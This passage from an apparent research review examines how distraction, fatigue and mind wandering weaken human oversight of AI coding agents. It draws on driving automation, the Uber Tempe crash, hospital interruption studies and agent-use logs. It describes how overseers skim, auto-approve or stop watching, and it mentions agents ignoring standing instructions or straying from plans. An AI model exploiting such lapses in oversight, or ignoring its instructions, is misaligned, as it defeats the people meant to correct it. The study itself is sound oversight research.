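The participants judged one answer at a time, with a browser to check it and several minutes to spend. Many redid the task themselves, which several said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life. Someone reviewing between other tasks would probably depend more on the check marks, so this display might do more harm then than it did in the study. A safer version would mark a requirement as met only after a check that doesn't rely on the agent's account.

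### The effort of checking

Reviewing an agent's work is tiring as well as slow. In *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 60 people did three Python tasks, both with and without AI help. The same model provided all the help, through suggestions in the code, a chat window or structured prompts. With AI help, they finished faster, wrote more correct code and had a lower workload.

But the help also created checking work. Fan and colleagues measured this "verification load" by combining several signs of it, including failed runs, rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. The measure partly accounted for how much people's stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next. However, the researchers didn't assign the checking work at random, so a task that was going badly could have caused both the extra checking and the stress.

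Fan and colleagues count pauses as part of the burden, which is in some tension with Dissanayake's finding that the people who fixed silent defects spent more time without typing. A tool that removed the pauses might make reviewing feel easier because people would think less. Tool makers would need to measure how many defects people catch, as well as how tired they are.

How people feel may also be a poor guide to how hard they are working. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) attached a small vibrating motor to the arm or shoulder of each of 20 computer science students. While reading short Java programs, the students had to press a button each time the motor buzzed, which was every three to five seconds. Slower responses indicate that the main task is taking more of a person's attention.

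The students responded 11.2% more slowly in tasks where they could ask Google's Gemini about the code, and were still 6.9% slower in the quiz that followed, when they could no longer use it. They rated their workload about the same either way, and their quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4. Most of the questions were easy for them, so the quiz couldn't have shown much benefit from the AI. About a quarter read the explanations instead of the code, and one of them said they "missed a lot of vital information" as a result.

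White's students didn't notice a difference in effort that showed up in their reaction times, which makes studies that rely on self-reports harder to interpret. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who judged AI-written code with the help of tests reported less mental effort than people who had no tests. The reduction may well be real, since the tests left fewer suggestions to evaluate and gave people something concrete to reason about.

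AI help can also free up time for checking. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers with AI help finished the earlier stages of their work faster and had more time left to verify and debug it. Of the 16 who let the AI write the code, 11 examined it by hand at that stage. But these programmers had only one program to work on. An overseer might use the saved time to start another agent, and her employer may encourage this. Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) reports that companies are rewarding staff for building and overseeing teams of agents, and it links some patterns of AI use to mental fatigue.

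In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), software engineers attributed the extra effort to being accountable for work they hadn't written. One felt obliged to go through the AI's output line by line. An engineer who does this will get tired, and *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes how tired reviewers may skim changes or miss reviews.

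### Making people think first

Software can also push people to think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of which were wrong.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three designs made people less likely to follow bad advice, though they still sometimes followed it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

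None of these participants had anything else to do during the 30 seconds. A developer in a meeting would probably spend that time listening to her colleague. Asking her to enter the total she expects before she sees the agent's answer is more promising, because she can't do it without thinking about the code. In the billing task, though, this would help only if someone had already chosen an example with a refund.

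### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to review an AI's output with or without a simultaneous second task. Jenkins and colleagues tested something similar, but with browser permissions. The claim that distraction harms reviews of finished work is therefore an inference. The people who fixed silent defects mostly did so by taking time, pausing and testing the right requirement, and a second task would leave less opportunity to do these things.

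White's experiment comes close because it gave students a second task, pressing a button in response to a buzz. But they did this both with and without AI, so the comparison shows how demanding the AI was and can't show how the second task affected their understanding.

Other studies tested related situations. In *Offloading under cognitive load*, people doing an attention-heavy task were willing to hand part of it to an algorithm, but the study didn't measure whether they could tell when an algorithm was wrong. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft studied people who managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice under time pressure. Time pressure is part of what a busy overseer faces, but a person can be rushed without having to divide their attention.

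Adapting Dissanayake's experiment would be a good start. Some participants could review the code while following a conversation they would be questioned about, and others could review it in silence. The researchers should record when each person first identifies the defect, so that time spent fixing it doesn't count as time spent looking. They should also count how often people reject correct code, to measure sensitivity.

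Choosing the second task would take care. In *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), people had to remember a pattern of dots while solving probability problems, and doing so made no difference to their reasoning. The memory task may have been too easy, or people may have written the pattern down. The paper suggests adjusting the difficulty to each person, for example by finding the level at which they get 75% of answers right.

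The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Suppose distraction reduced the share of silent defects that people fix from 39% to 25%. If defects are independent, researchers would need about 170 defects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, nearly five times as many as Dissanayake and colleagues had in total. A smaller study could easily find no significant effect even if distracted reviewers were missing many more defects.

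## Field studies and accident reports from driving and medicine

Drivers of partly automated cars have been supervising machines while doing other things for about a decade. The car steers, brakes and keeps its distance, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when the car makes a mistake. Hospital studies provide a different kind of evidence. Researchers have followed nurses and doctors through interrupted shifts and counted their errors.

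### Four weeks in a car that steers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, worked with MIT to lend 29 people a Volvo for four weeks each. The car's Pilot Assist feature controls its speed and keeps it in its lane. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) used video from 139 hours of highway driving to measure how often drivers were busy with something else, such as using a phone, pressing dashboard buttons, eating or grooming.

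Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on other activities.

| Group | Without automation, weeks 1–2 | Without automation, weeks 3–4 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
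| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted when using Pilot Assist than when driving without it. By the last two weeks, their distraction while using it had more than tripled. From the start, drivers in group C spent about a third of their time with Pilot Assist on other activities.

The results for groups A and B come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in total, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. Group C used it for about 26 hours over the month. Its drivers spent more time on highways, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Any of these differences, or the software, could explain why group C was so distracted. Someone who runs agents all day is probably more like group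 C, at least in how much they use the automation.

Phones accounted for only part of the distraction. With Pilot Assist on, the share of time drivers spent manipulating a phone rose from 1.3% to 6.3% in group A, but it fell to zero in group B and stayed below 1% in group C. Group B's increase in distraction came from activities such as eating and grooming. The study is therefore better evidence that drivers find something else to do than that they turn to their phones. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported a similar change, but it was based on the drivers in group A, so it isn't independent evidence.

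Reagan and colleagues measured how distracted drivers were, but not which hazards they missed as a result. Another MIT project, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, examined 18,928 occasions when Tesla's Autopilot disengaged and found 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. It concluded, more reassuringly, that drivers had remained vigilant enough to deal with these situations. However, because the project only examined disengagements, it would not have counted problems that drivers overlooked while Autopilot stayed on.

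Drivers do intervene when they notice the car driving badly. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 Tesla users, most of whom had access to both Autopilot and a more advanced system for ordinary streets. They described switching the automation off when they expected it to fail, when it braked harshly or steered erratically, and when it made their passengers uncomfortable. Nordhoff recruited them from online communities for owners, so they may have paid more attention to the technology than most drivers. They could also feel the car's movements and see their passengers' reactions, whereas a coding agent that misunderstands a request gives its overseer no such signals.

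### Attention checks that drivers learned to pass

Cars with partial automation usually monitor drivers for inattention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to these checks during a month with a Tesla Model 3. The car checked for attention by sensing small movements of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a silent reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

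The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). About half appeared while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. In 72 cases the warning escalated because the driver responded too slowly, and 16 of these ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts, so losing Autopilot for a trip evidently didn't change that person's habits quickly.

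Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, and in the seconds around them drivers looked away from the road more, took both hands off the wheel more and did more things unrelated to driving. The rate of escalated warnings still fell by 64%, as drivers learned how long they could ignore the road and how to silence the reminder when it came.

If an agent app showed overseers the prompt "Are you still watching?", they would probably get into the habit of tapping Yes. A question they could answer only by following the trace, such as which test the agent was trying to fix, would be a better check of whether they were paying attention.

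Cameras measure drivers' attention more directly, but they also have gaps. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, none of 14 systems met all the requirements for monitoring drivers. A BMW system didn't react when testers covered the driver's face or the camera, and Ford's systems, which came closest to passing, didn't detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else.

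Drivers may tolerate cameras fairly well. In *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 owners of cars with a camera that can monitor them even when they are driving without automation, and 87% said they had it on for most or all of their drives. Users of coding agents have been less patient with permission prompts, perhaps because prompts interrupt careful people as often as careless ones. A camera on an overseer's phone could detect whether she was looking at the screen, but not whether she was comparing the agent's command with her request.

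### Late reactions and missing reactions

Simulator studies usually measure how long drivers take to resume control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies, many of them in simulators. Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device or doing another visual task. They were quicker if they had experienced a takeover earlier in the same experiment, so repeated trials may underestimate how long drivers would take on the road.

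Delays of a few seconds, which matter greatly in a car, hardly matter when an agent is waiting for permission. But a test-track experiment found a problem that applies more readily to agents. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a highly reliable automated car. After about 30 minutes, the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it.

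These drivers saw the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it. In signal detection terms, their criterion for intervening was too high. The developer in the meeting could make the same mistake even with her full attention on the prompt. She might notice that the command affects the shared server but assume that there is a good reason for it, or that the model screening the agent's commands would have blocked anything dangerous.

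### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a paid operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs what the car and the operator did.

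The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. She spent 34% of that moving time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put the phone. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

| Seconds before impact | What the automated system did | What the operator did |
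|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternated between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision, but held back emergency action for one second | |
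| About 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer |

The system had detected the pedestrian in good time but never classified her correctly. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

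When the system finally detected the danger, it did nothing for a second and gave no warning. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It had also designed the system not to brake hard when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. In both cases, Uber was relying on the operator. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

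The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively, and doing too little about their complacency. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle tests.

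Uber had also disabled two other safeguards during automated driving, the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. In these simulations, the standard Volvo system avoided her in 17 cases and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

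About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. That person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, but with a tablet the operator could do this alone. The change let Uber run more cars. According to the NTSB, it also removed someone who could have spotted the hazard and whose presence could have reminded the operator of her duties.

Uber banned phones and filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. This operator had never been in trouble and had received a performance award. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On her first lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without consequences. If people learn how reliable automation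 is from their own experience, each time she looked down without incident would have made the next time seem safer.

She told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she wasn't using it. Interviews alone can't establish what people were doing before an accident, and ordinary accident records have the same weakness. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) compared police reports with data from safe-driving apps. Drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, but police recorded phone use in less than 1% of the same crashes. The app figures include drivers who had unlocked their phones for navigation, but IIHS found nearly as much undercounting when it excluded them.

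A company can come to depend on one person's attention through several separate decisions, each made for a practical reason, as Uber did before the crash. Afterward, Uber brought back the second person, kept Volvo's braking switched on, ended the one-second delay, and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. An employer who wants one person to supervise eight agents could check what would stop a harmful action if that person were looking elsewhere.

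Driving has no close equivalent of plan approval or checking finished code. A driver who sees a pedestrian doesn't have to remember an earlier request to know that the car should avoid her, and a bad decision usually has consequences within seconds. Drivers also risk their own lives, which should make them more careful than someone supervising an agent. Evidence from driving therefore applies best to watching a live run in which the agent can do something irreversible without asking, and it can't be used to estimate the error rate for reviewing a diff.

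### Interrupted nurses and doctors

Preparing a drug or reading a scan is closer to checking finished work, because an error may go unnoticed for hours. For *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors* (2010), Westbrook, Woods and colleagues watched 98 nurses at two Sydney hospitals prepare and give 4,271 drug doses. They recorded interruptions and lapses in procedure as they happened, then compared the drugs given with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

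Interruptions occurred during 53% of the administrations. Each interruption was associated with 12.7% more clinical errors and 12.1% more lapses in procedure. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses were no less likely to make clinical errors.

| Interruptions | Administrations with a clinical error |
|---|---|
| None | 25.3% |
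| One or more | 24.7% |
| Three | 38.9% |

The middle row, calculated from the published totals, shows that interrupted administrations as a whole had no more errors than uninterrupted ones. The higher raw rate appears only among the small minority with several interruptions. Those may have involved sicker patients, more complicated drugs or more chaotic moments on the ward, any of which could cause both interruptions and errors. The analysis accounted for differences between nurses and hospitals, but an observational study can't rule out the effects of other things that made those administrations difficult.

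Prescribing is more like reviewing an agent's plan, since the doctor has to combine facts about the patient with knowledge of the drug. In *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue and working memory capacity*, Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018) observed 36 doctors in an Australian emergency department for 120 hours. Twenty-eight of them wrote 239 medication orders, containing 208 errors. Doctors made errors at 2.8 times the usual rate when interrupted while prescribing, and at 1.9 times when multitasking.

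This is one of the few studies to measure interruptions and multitasking separately in the same people at work. We can't conclude from it that interruptions do more harm than multitasking, because the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.5 for interruptions and from 1.4 to 2.6 for multitasking. Doctors with better working memory made fewer errors, as we would expect if the difficulty is keeping a half-finished decision in mind.

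In an earlier study of 40 emergency doctors, *The impact of interruptions on clinicians' task completion* (2010), Westbrook and other colleagues found that doctors didn't return to 18.5% of interrupted tasks while under observation. Among the tasks they did finish, doctors spent less time on interrupted ones than on uninterrupted ones, perhaps because they hurried or cut steps. This result appeared only after the researchers corrected for the fact that longer tasks offer more opportunities for interruption. Before the correction, interrupted tasks seemed to take longer. Analyses of agent-use logs need the same correction, since a reviewer is more likely to receive a message during a 40-minute diff than during a two-minute one.

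Radiologists look for abnormalities that nothing has flagged, much as a reviewer looks for silent defects. Balint, Steenburg and colleagues (2014), in *Do telephone call interruptions have an impact on radiology resident diagnostic accuracy?*, compared trainees' preliminary reports with the final ones by senior doctors. Trainees had received an average of 4.2 calls in the hour before a report with a major discrepancy, compared with 3.2 before one that the senior doctor agreed with. Each additional call was associated with a 12% higher likelihood of error. But a busy hour also brings more scans, so the errors may have come from rushing rather than from the calls.

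In an experiment reported in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, Williams and Drew (2017) had people search chest scans for small growths that can indicate lung cancer, and interrupted half the searches with arithmetic. The interruptions made the searches longer but no less accurate. Eye tracking suggested that people had forgotten which parts of the lungs they had already searched, and searched some again. They could take the extra time in the experiment, but on a busy night shift, or with four other agents waiting, a person might stop early and miss growths or defects.

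Hospitals have also tried to prevent interruptions. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention to reduce interruptions during medication administration*, randomly assigned eight wards to carry on as usual or adopt several measures, including vests with a message not to disturb the nurse. Compared with the other wards, these measures prevented about 15 unrelated interruptions per 100 drugs given. Nurses found the vests hot and cumbersome, and only 48% wanted the measures to become hospital policy.

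The trial was designed to measure interruptions, so it does not show how much safer patients were. If each interruption really causes 12.7% more clinical errors, preventing 15 interruptions per 100 administrations would reduce errors by only about 2%. Silencing notifications during code review might also achieve little if most reviews have few interruptions.

The medical studies also didn't look at people supervising an automated system. The nurses and doctors were mostly doing the work themselves, so they had no reason to assume that a system had already got it right. These studies are better evidence of how interruptions affect careful work than of how people judge an agent, and they provide little evidence about reading on a phone.

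### When there is nothing else to do

Even without a phone or notifications, overseers can be distracted by thoughts unrelated to the task, which psychologists call mind wandering. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews studies in which mind wandering took up between 24% and 60% of people's time. It is more common in easy, long or monotonous tasks, and researchers have suggested it as a cause of road accidents, plane crashes and medical errors.

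In one study in the review, Casner and Schooler had pilots fly the approach to an airport in a simulator. Pilots' minds wandered more when the automation did more of the flying and they didn't need to interact with it. The automation should have given them time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated things instead.

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested whether people's minds wander more when they trust the automation. Sixteen people supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles, for about 50 minutes on each of two days. Their only other task was answering an occasional questionnaire about what they were thinking. The autopilot chose the wrong direction at 7% of the obstacles on one day and 40% on the other.

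People reported unrelated thoughts 30% of the time during the first ten minutes and 47% of the time during the last ten. In another 33% of the later reports, they were thinking about something related to the task, such as how well they were doing, instead of watching for what the autopilot would do next. Their attention was fully on the task in only the remaining 20% or so.

People trusted the unreliable autopilot less than the reliable one, but their minds wandered to unrelated things about as often with both. This fits poorly with the idea that people stop paying attention because they have decided it is safe to do so. With only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it doesn't support the hope that an agent's frequent mistakes will keep its overseer alert.

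Participants also had to click a button to acknowledge every manoeuvre the autopilot made, which is similar to approving routine prompts. Clicking evidently didn't keep their minds on the task. While their minds were wandering, they reported less mental effort, and their pupils were smaller, which is consistent with that report.

These findings seem to conflict with the engine-gauge experiments, in which people with nothing else to do caught nearly all the malfunctions. But someone whose mind wanders for a few seconds can still catch a fault that remains visible when her attention returns. The malfunctions in those experiments were also frequent and easy to recognise. An overseer whose mind wanders while an agent explains a mistaken assumption may not get another chance to catch it, because the next forty steps will all look reasonable if she accepts the assumption.

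Because people's minds wander even without phones, comparing a distracted overseer with a perfectly attentive one exaggerates what a phone ban would achieve. The fairer comparison is with someone who has been watching an agent's steps scroll by for 50 minutes. Phones can still do further harm, because a daydreaming driver has the road in view and may notice a pedestrian who suddenly appears, while a driver watching television has to look up first.

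Giving people a part in the work may help more than telling them to concentrate. Some partly automated cars let the driver steer a little without switching the automation off, and IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that people who drive these cars are more inclined to take an active role. Similarly, someone overseeing an AI agent might write one of the tests or choose between two designs while the agent works, since either task would require her to understand what it is doing.

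## Logs, interviews and trials from daily agent use

People who oversee AI agents usually decide for themselves how closely to watch and what else to do in the meantime. Records of their ordinary work can show these choices but rarely show what the overseers missed, because nobody planted errors in the work beforehand.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code then asked for approval before each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

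Users can also stop Claude while it works. Anthropic counted these interruptions per turn. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Users who had had around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same figures, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are accurate, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

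### Better supervision or less of it?

Some of the evidence fits Anthropic's interpretation. The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to correct it or give it missing technical context, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupted for these reasons must have been paying some attention.

Other evidence suggests that people simply supervise less. Anthropic's engineers say that repeated approvals lead people to stop paying close attention. One way to avoid the prompts was a setting that Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Auto-approval could therefore have risen because users tired of the prompts or because they became skilled enough not to need them.

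Interruptions might also have risen only because more sessions were auto-approved. Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer object to a command by refusing it, so they have to interrupt instead. For this to explain the whole rise from 5% to 9% of turns as auto-approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others, assuming that these rates don't change with experience and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. That gap seems too large for this to be the whole explanation, but it likely accounts for some of the rise.

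Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. The experienced group is also unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published its analysis in mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working this way may have left long before reaching 750.

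Experienced users could make more useful interruptions without catching a larger share of Claude's errors. If 32% of interruptions supply corrections or context at every level of experience, these useful interruptions rise with experience from 16 to 29 per 1,000 turns. But if Claude also makes 80% more errors on experienced users' harder tasks, those users catch about the same share of errors as beginners.

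Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise in interruptions among users as good signs. Either interpretation may be right, but if better supervision can raise or lower the number of interventions, we can't use that number to judge whether supervision improved.

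A user who reads the trace closely and finds nothing wrong leaves the same log as a user who isn't looking. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know which turns contained errors and whether the user was looking. Anthropic's later experiment with dangerous prompts provided one of these two pieces of information, but only for prompts. The February figures also predate Anthropic's change to make automatic screening the default on most plans.

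Agents also seem to get less supervision on harder tasks. When customers ran their own agents through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when Claude is unsure, but not when it is wrong and confident, because then it won't ask.

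### What developers do before and after a run

Interviews can reveal work that logs don't record. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four forms of oversight.

| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it hard |
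|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Wrote standing instructions and listed forbidden actions before assigning a task | Agents sometimes ignored the instructions |
| Co-planning | Drafted plans with the agent and split the work into small pieces | Developers couldn't tell how much detail an agent needed |
| Real-time monitoring | Glanced at the agent's steps and stopped it if something looked wrong | An agent that had gone off track was hard to redirect |
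| Post hoc review | Read the diff, ran tests and asked for fixes | They hadn't written the code, and each fix meant reviewing it again |

The developers can do much of this work when they are free to concentrate. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, which protects them even if the agent tries to delete one while he is in a meeting. Judging these developers only by what they did during a run would underestimate their oversight.

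The developers did very little while the agent was running. Most never made a point of looking at its reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards.

Anthropic's logs are consistent with this, since the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A wrong assumption early in a run that long can spoil the rest of it. Individual commands are also no safer in small tasks, because an agent can delete a colleague's branches in a few seconds.

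### Four shortcuts

The developers talked more about reviewing finished work than about any other form of oversight, and they had four ways of doing it faster.

Several developers treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One said he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. This works only if the agent follows the plan, and another developer complained that agents sometimes "go on a tangent".

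Others relied on passing tests. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people made sure the tests covered everything the designers wanted. That is hard to do, since every silent defect in Dissanayake's experiment passed the required checks.

Developers also skimmed code by looking over function names and inputs, or by asking the agent for a diagram of how data moved through a large change. A diagram can show that a component is missing but is unlikely to show that the code compares two time values incorrectly.

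The last shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar work. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and said the code "looked legit", but he admitted he couldn't judge code in that language. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the agents are right, but it is weaker than it seems if both tend to make the same mistakes.

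Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether these practices were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, then agreed to call them imperfect but necessary. How much people relied on them depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations.

All 17 were frequent users, mostly at well-funded companies, and they described agents from mid-2025. People with less programming experience may have to trust the agent more often. Live monitoring may no longer be optional for someone who now gives an agent an afternoon's work.

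### Waiting for an agent

Even a short task leaves the overseer waiting for a minute or two. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily at a large technology company (four software engineers, four designers and four researchers). Each described two or three recent times they had waited for an agent.

Eleven of the 12 participants had switched to other work while waiting for an agent, and seven had used their phones or social media. They found it hard to choose what to do because they couldn't predict how long they would wait. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", and that the worst case was opening Twitter and spending longer there than intended.

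Ten of the 12 also said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes. Sometimes this worked, as when one person saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But they mostly found the trace hard to follow and felt they were wasting their time. One person without a technical background said, "I basically trust it." Another person often didn't notice that a run had finished, even while watching for it.

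These accounts suggest that people may stop watching for reasons other than carelessness. If someone usually learns nothing from watching for two minutes, leaving is reasonable, and keeping people watching the trace would do little good unless they could understand it.

### A panel that kept people near the agent

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's window. It follows the run, lists decisions the agent made without being asked, and suggests ideas to explore. The user can ask it questions or use it to draft the next request, but it can't change the agent's work.

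Sixteen people tried the panel. Eight made short promotional videos with an agent, and eight built small web tools. Each person did one task with the panel and one without, for about 15 minutes each, and could do whatever they normally would while waiting. The median wait was 72 seconds with the panel and 76 without. The ratings below are medians on a seven-point scale.

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
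|---|---|---|
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time spent on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| "My attention drifted away" | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Noticed choices they hadn't asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 |

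Without the panel, people texted their partners, answered their managers, shopped and looked at lunch menus. Six of the 16 described being interrupted a second time, when they had to break off the side task to check the agent. "Your vigilance is everywhere," one said. Pu and colleagues argue that in an ordinary interruption a person leaves one task, does another and then returns, but someone who leaves a running agent still has to keep track of it and so is monitoring two things at once.

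The laboratory studies of interruption measure only part of the burden on an agent's user, who has to keep deciding whether to go back to the task. In Monk's experiments, the computer decided when students returned.

The panel clearly kept people closer to the agent, but whether it made them better overseers is less clear. The last two differences in the table could easily be due to chance, and Pu and colleagues didn't plant errors or score the finished work. The best evidence of better oversight comes from six participants who said they had discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One realised from the panel what kind of game the agent was building, and stepped in. In the other condition, he had understood what the agent was doing only when he saw the result.

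People can also stay on the tab without watching the agent. One participant kept the agent on screen while using a phone, which the browser's records would count as staying. Many people who had the panel paid more attention to it than to the agent's code, so they may have replaced an unrelated second task with a related one.

That would help explain why mental demand doubled. People welcomed some of the extra thinking, but they also had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One person followed up a suggestion and found another waiting, then felt caught in a loop of thinking ahead. A designer wanted to know why the agent had chosen a font, but she received questions about an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent.

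Five participants said the panel's novelty affected how much they used it, and nobody used it for longer than one short task. They might ignore it after a month. A version for overseers could drop the new ideas and list only decisions that depart from the request. It would take less effort to use and keep the part that helped catch problems.

### How many agents people run at once

Some people fill the wait by starting another agent. How common this is depends on whom researchers ask.

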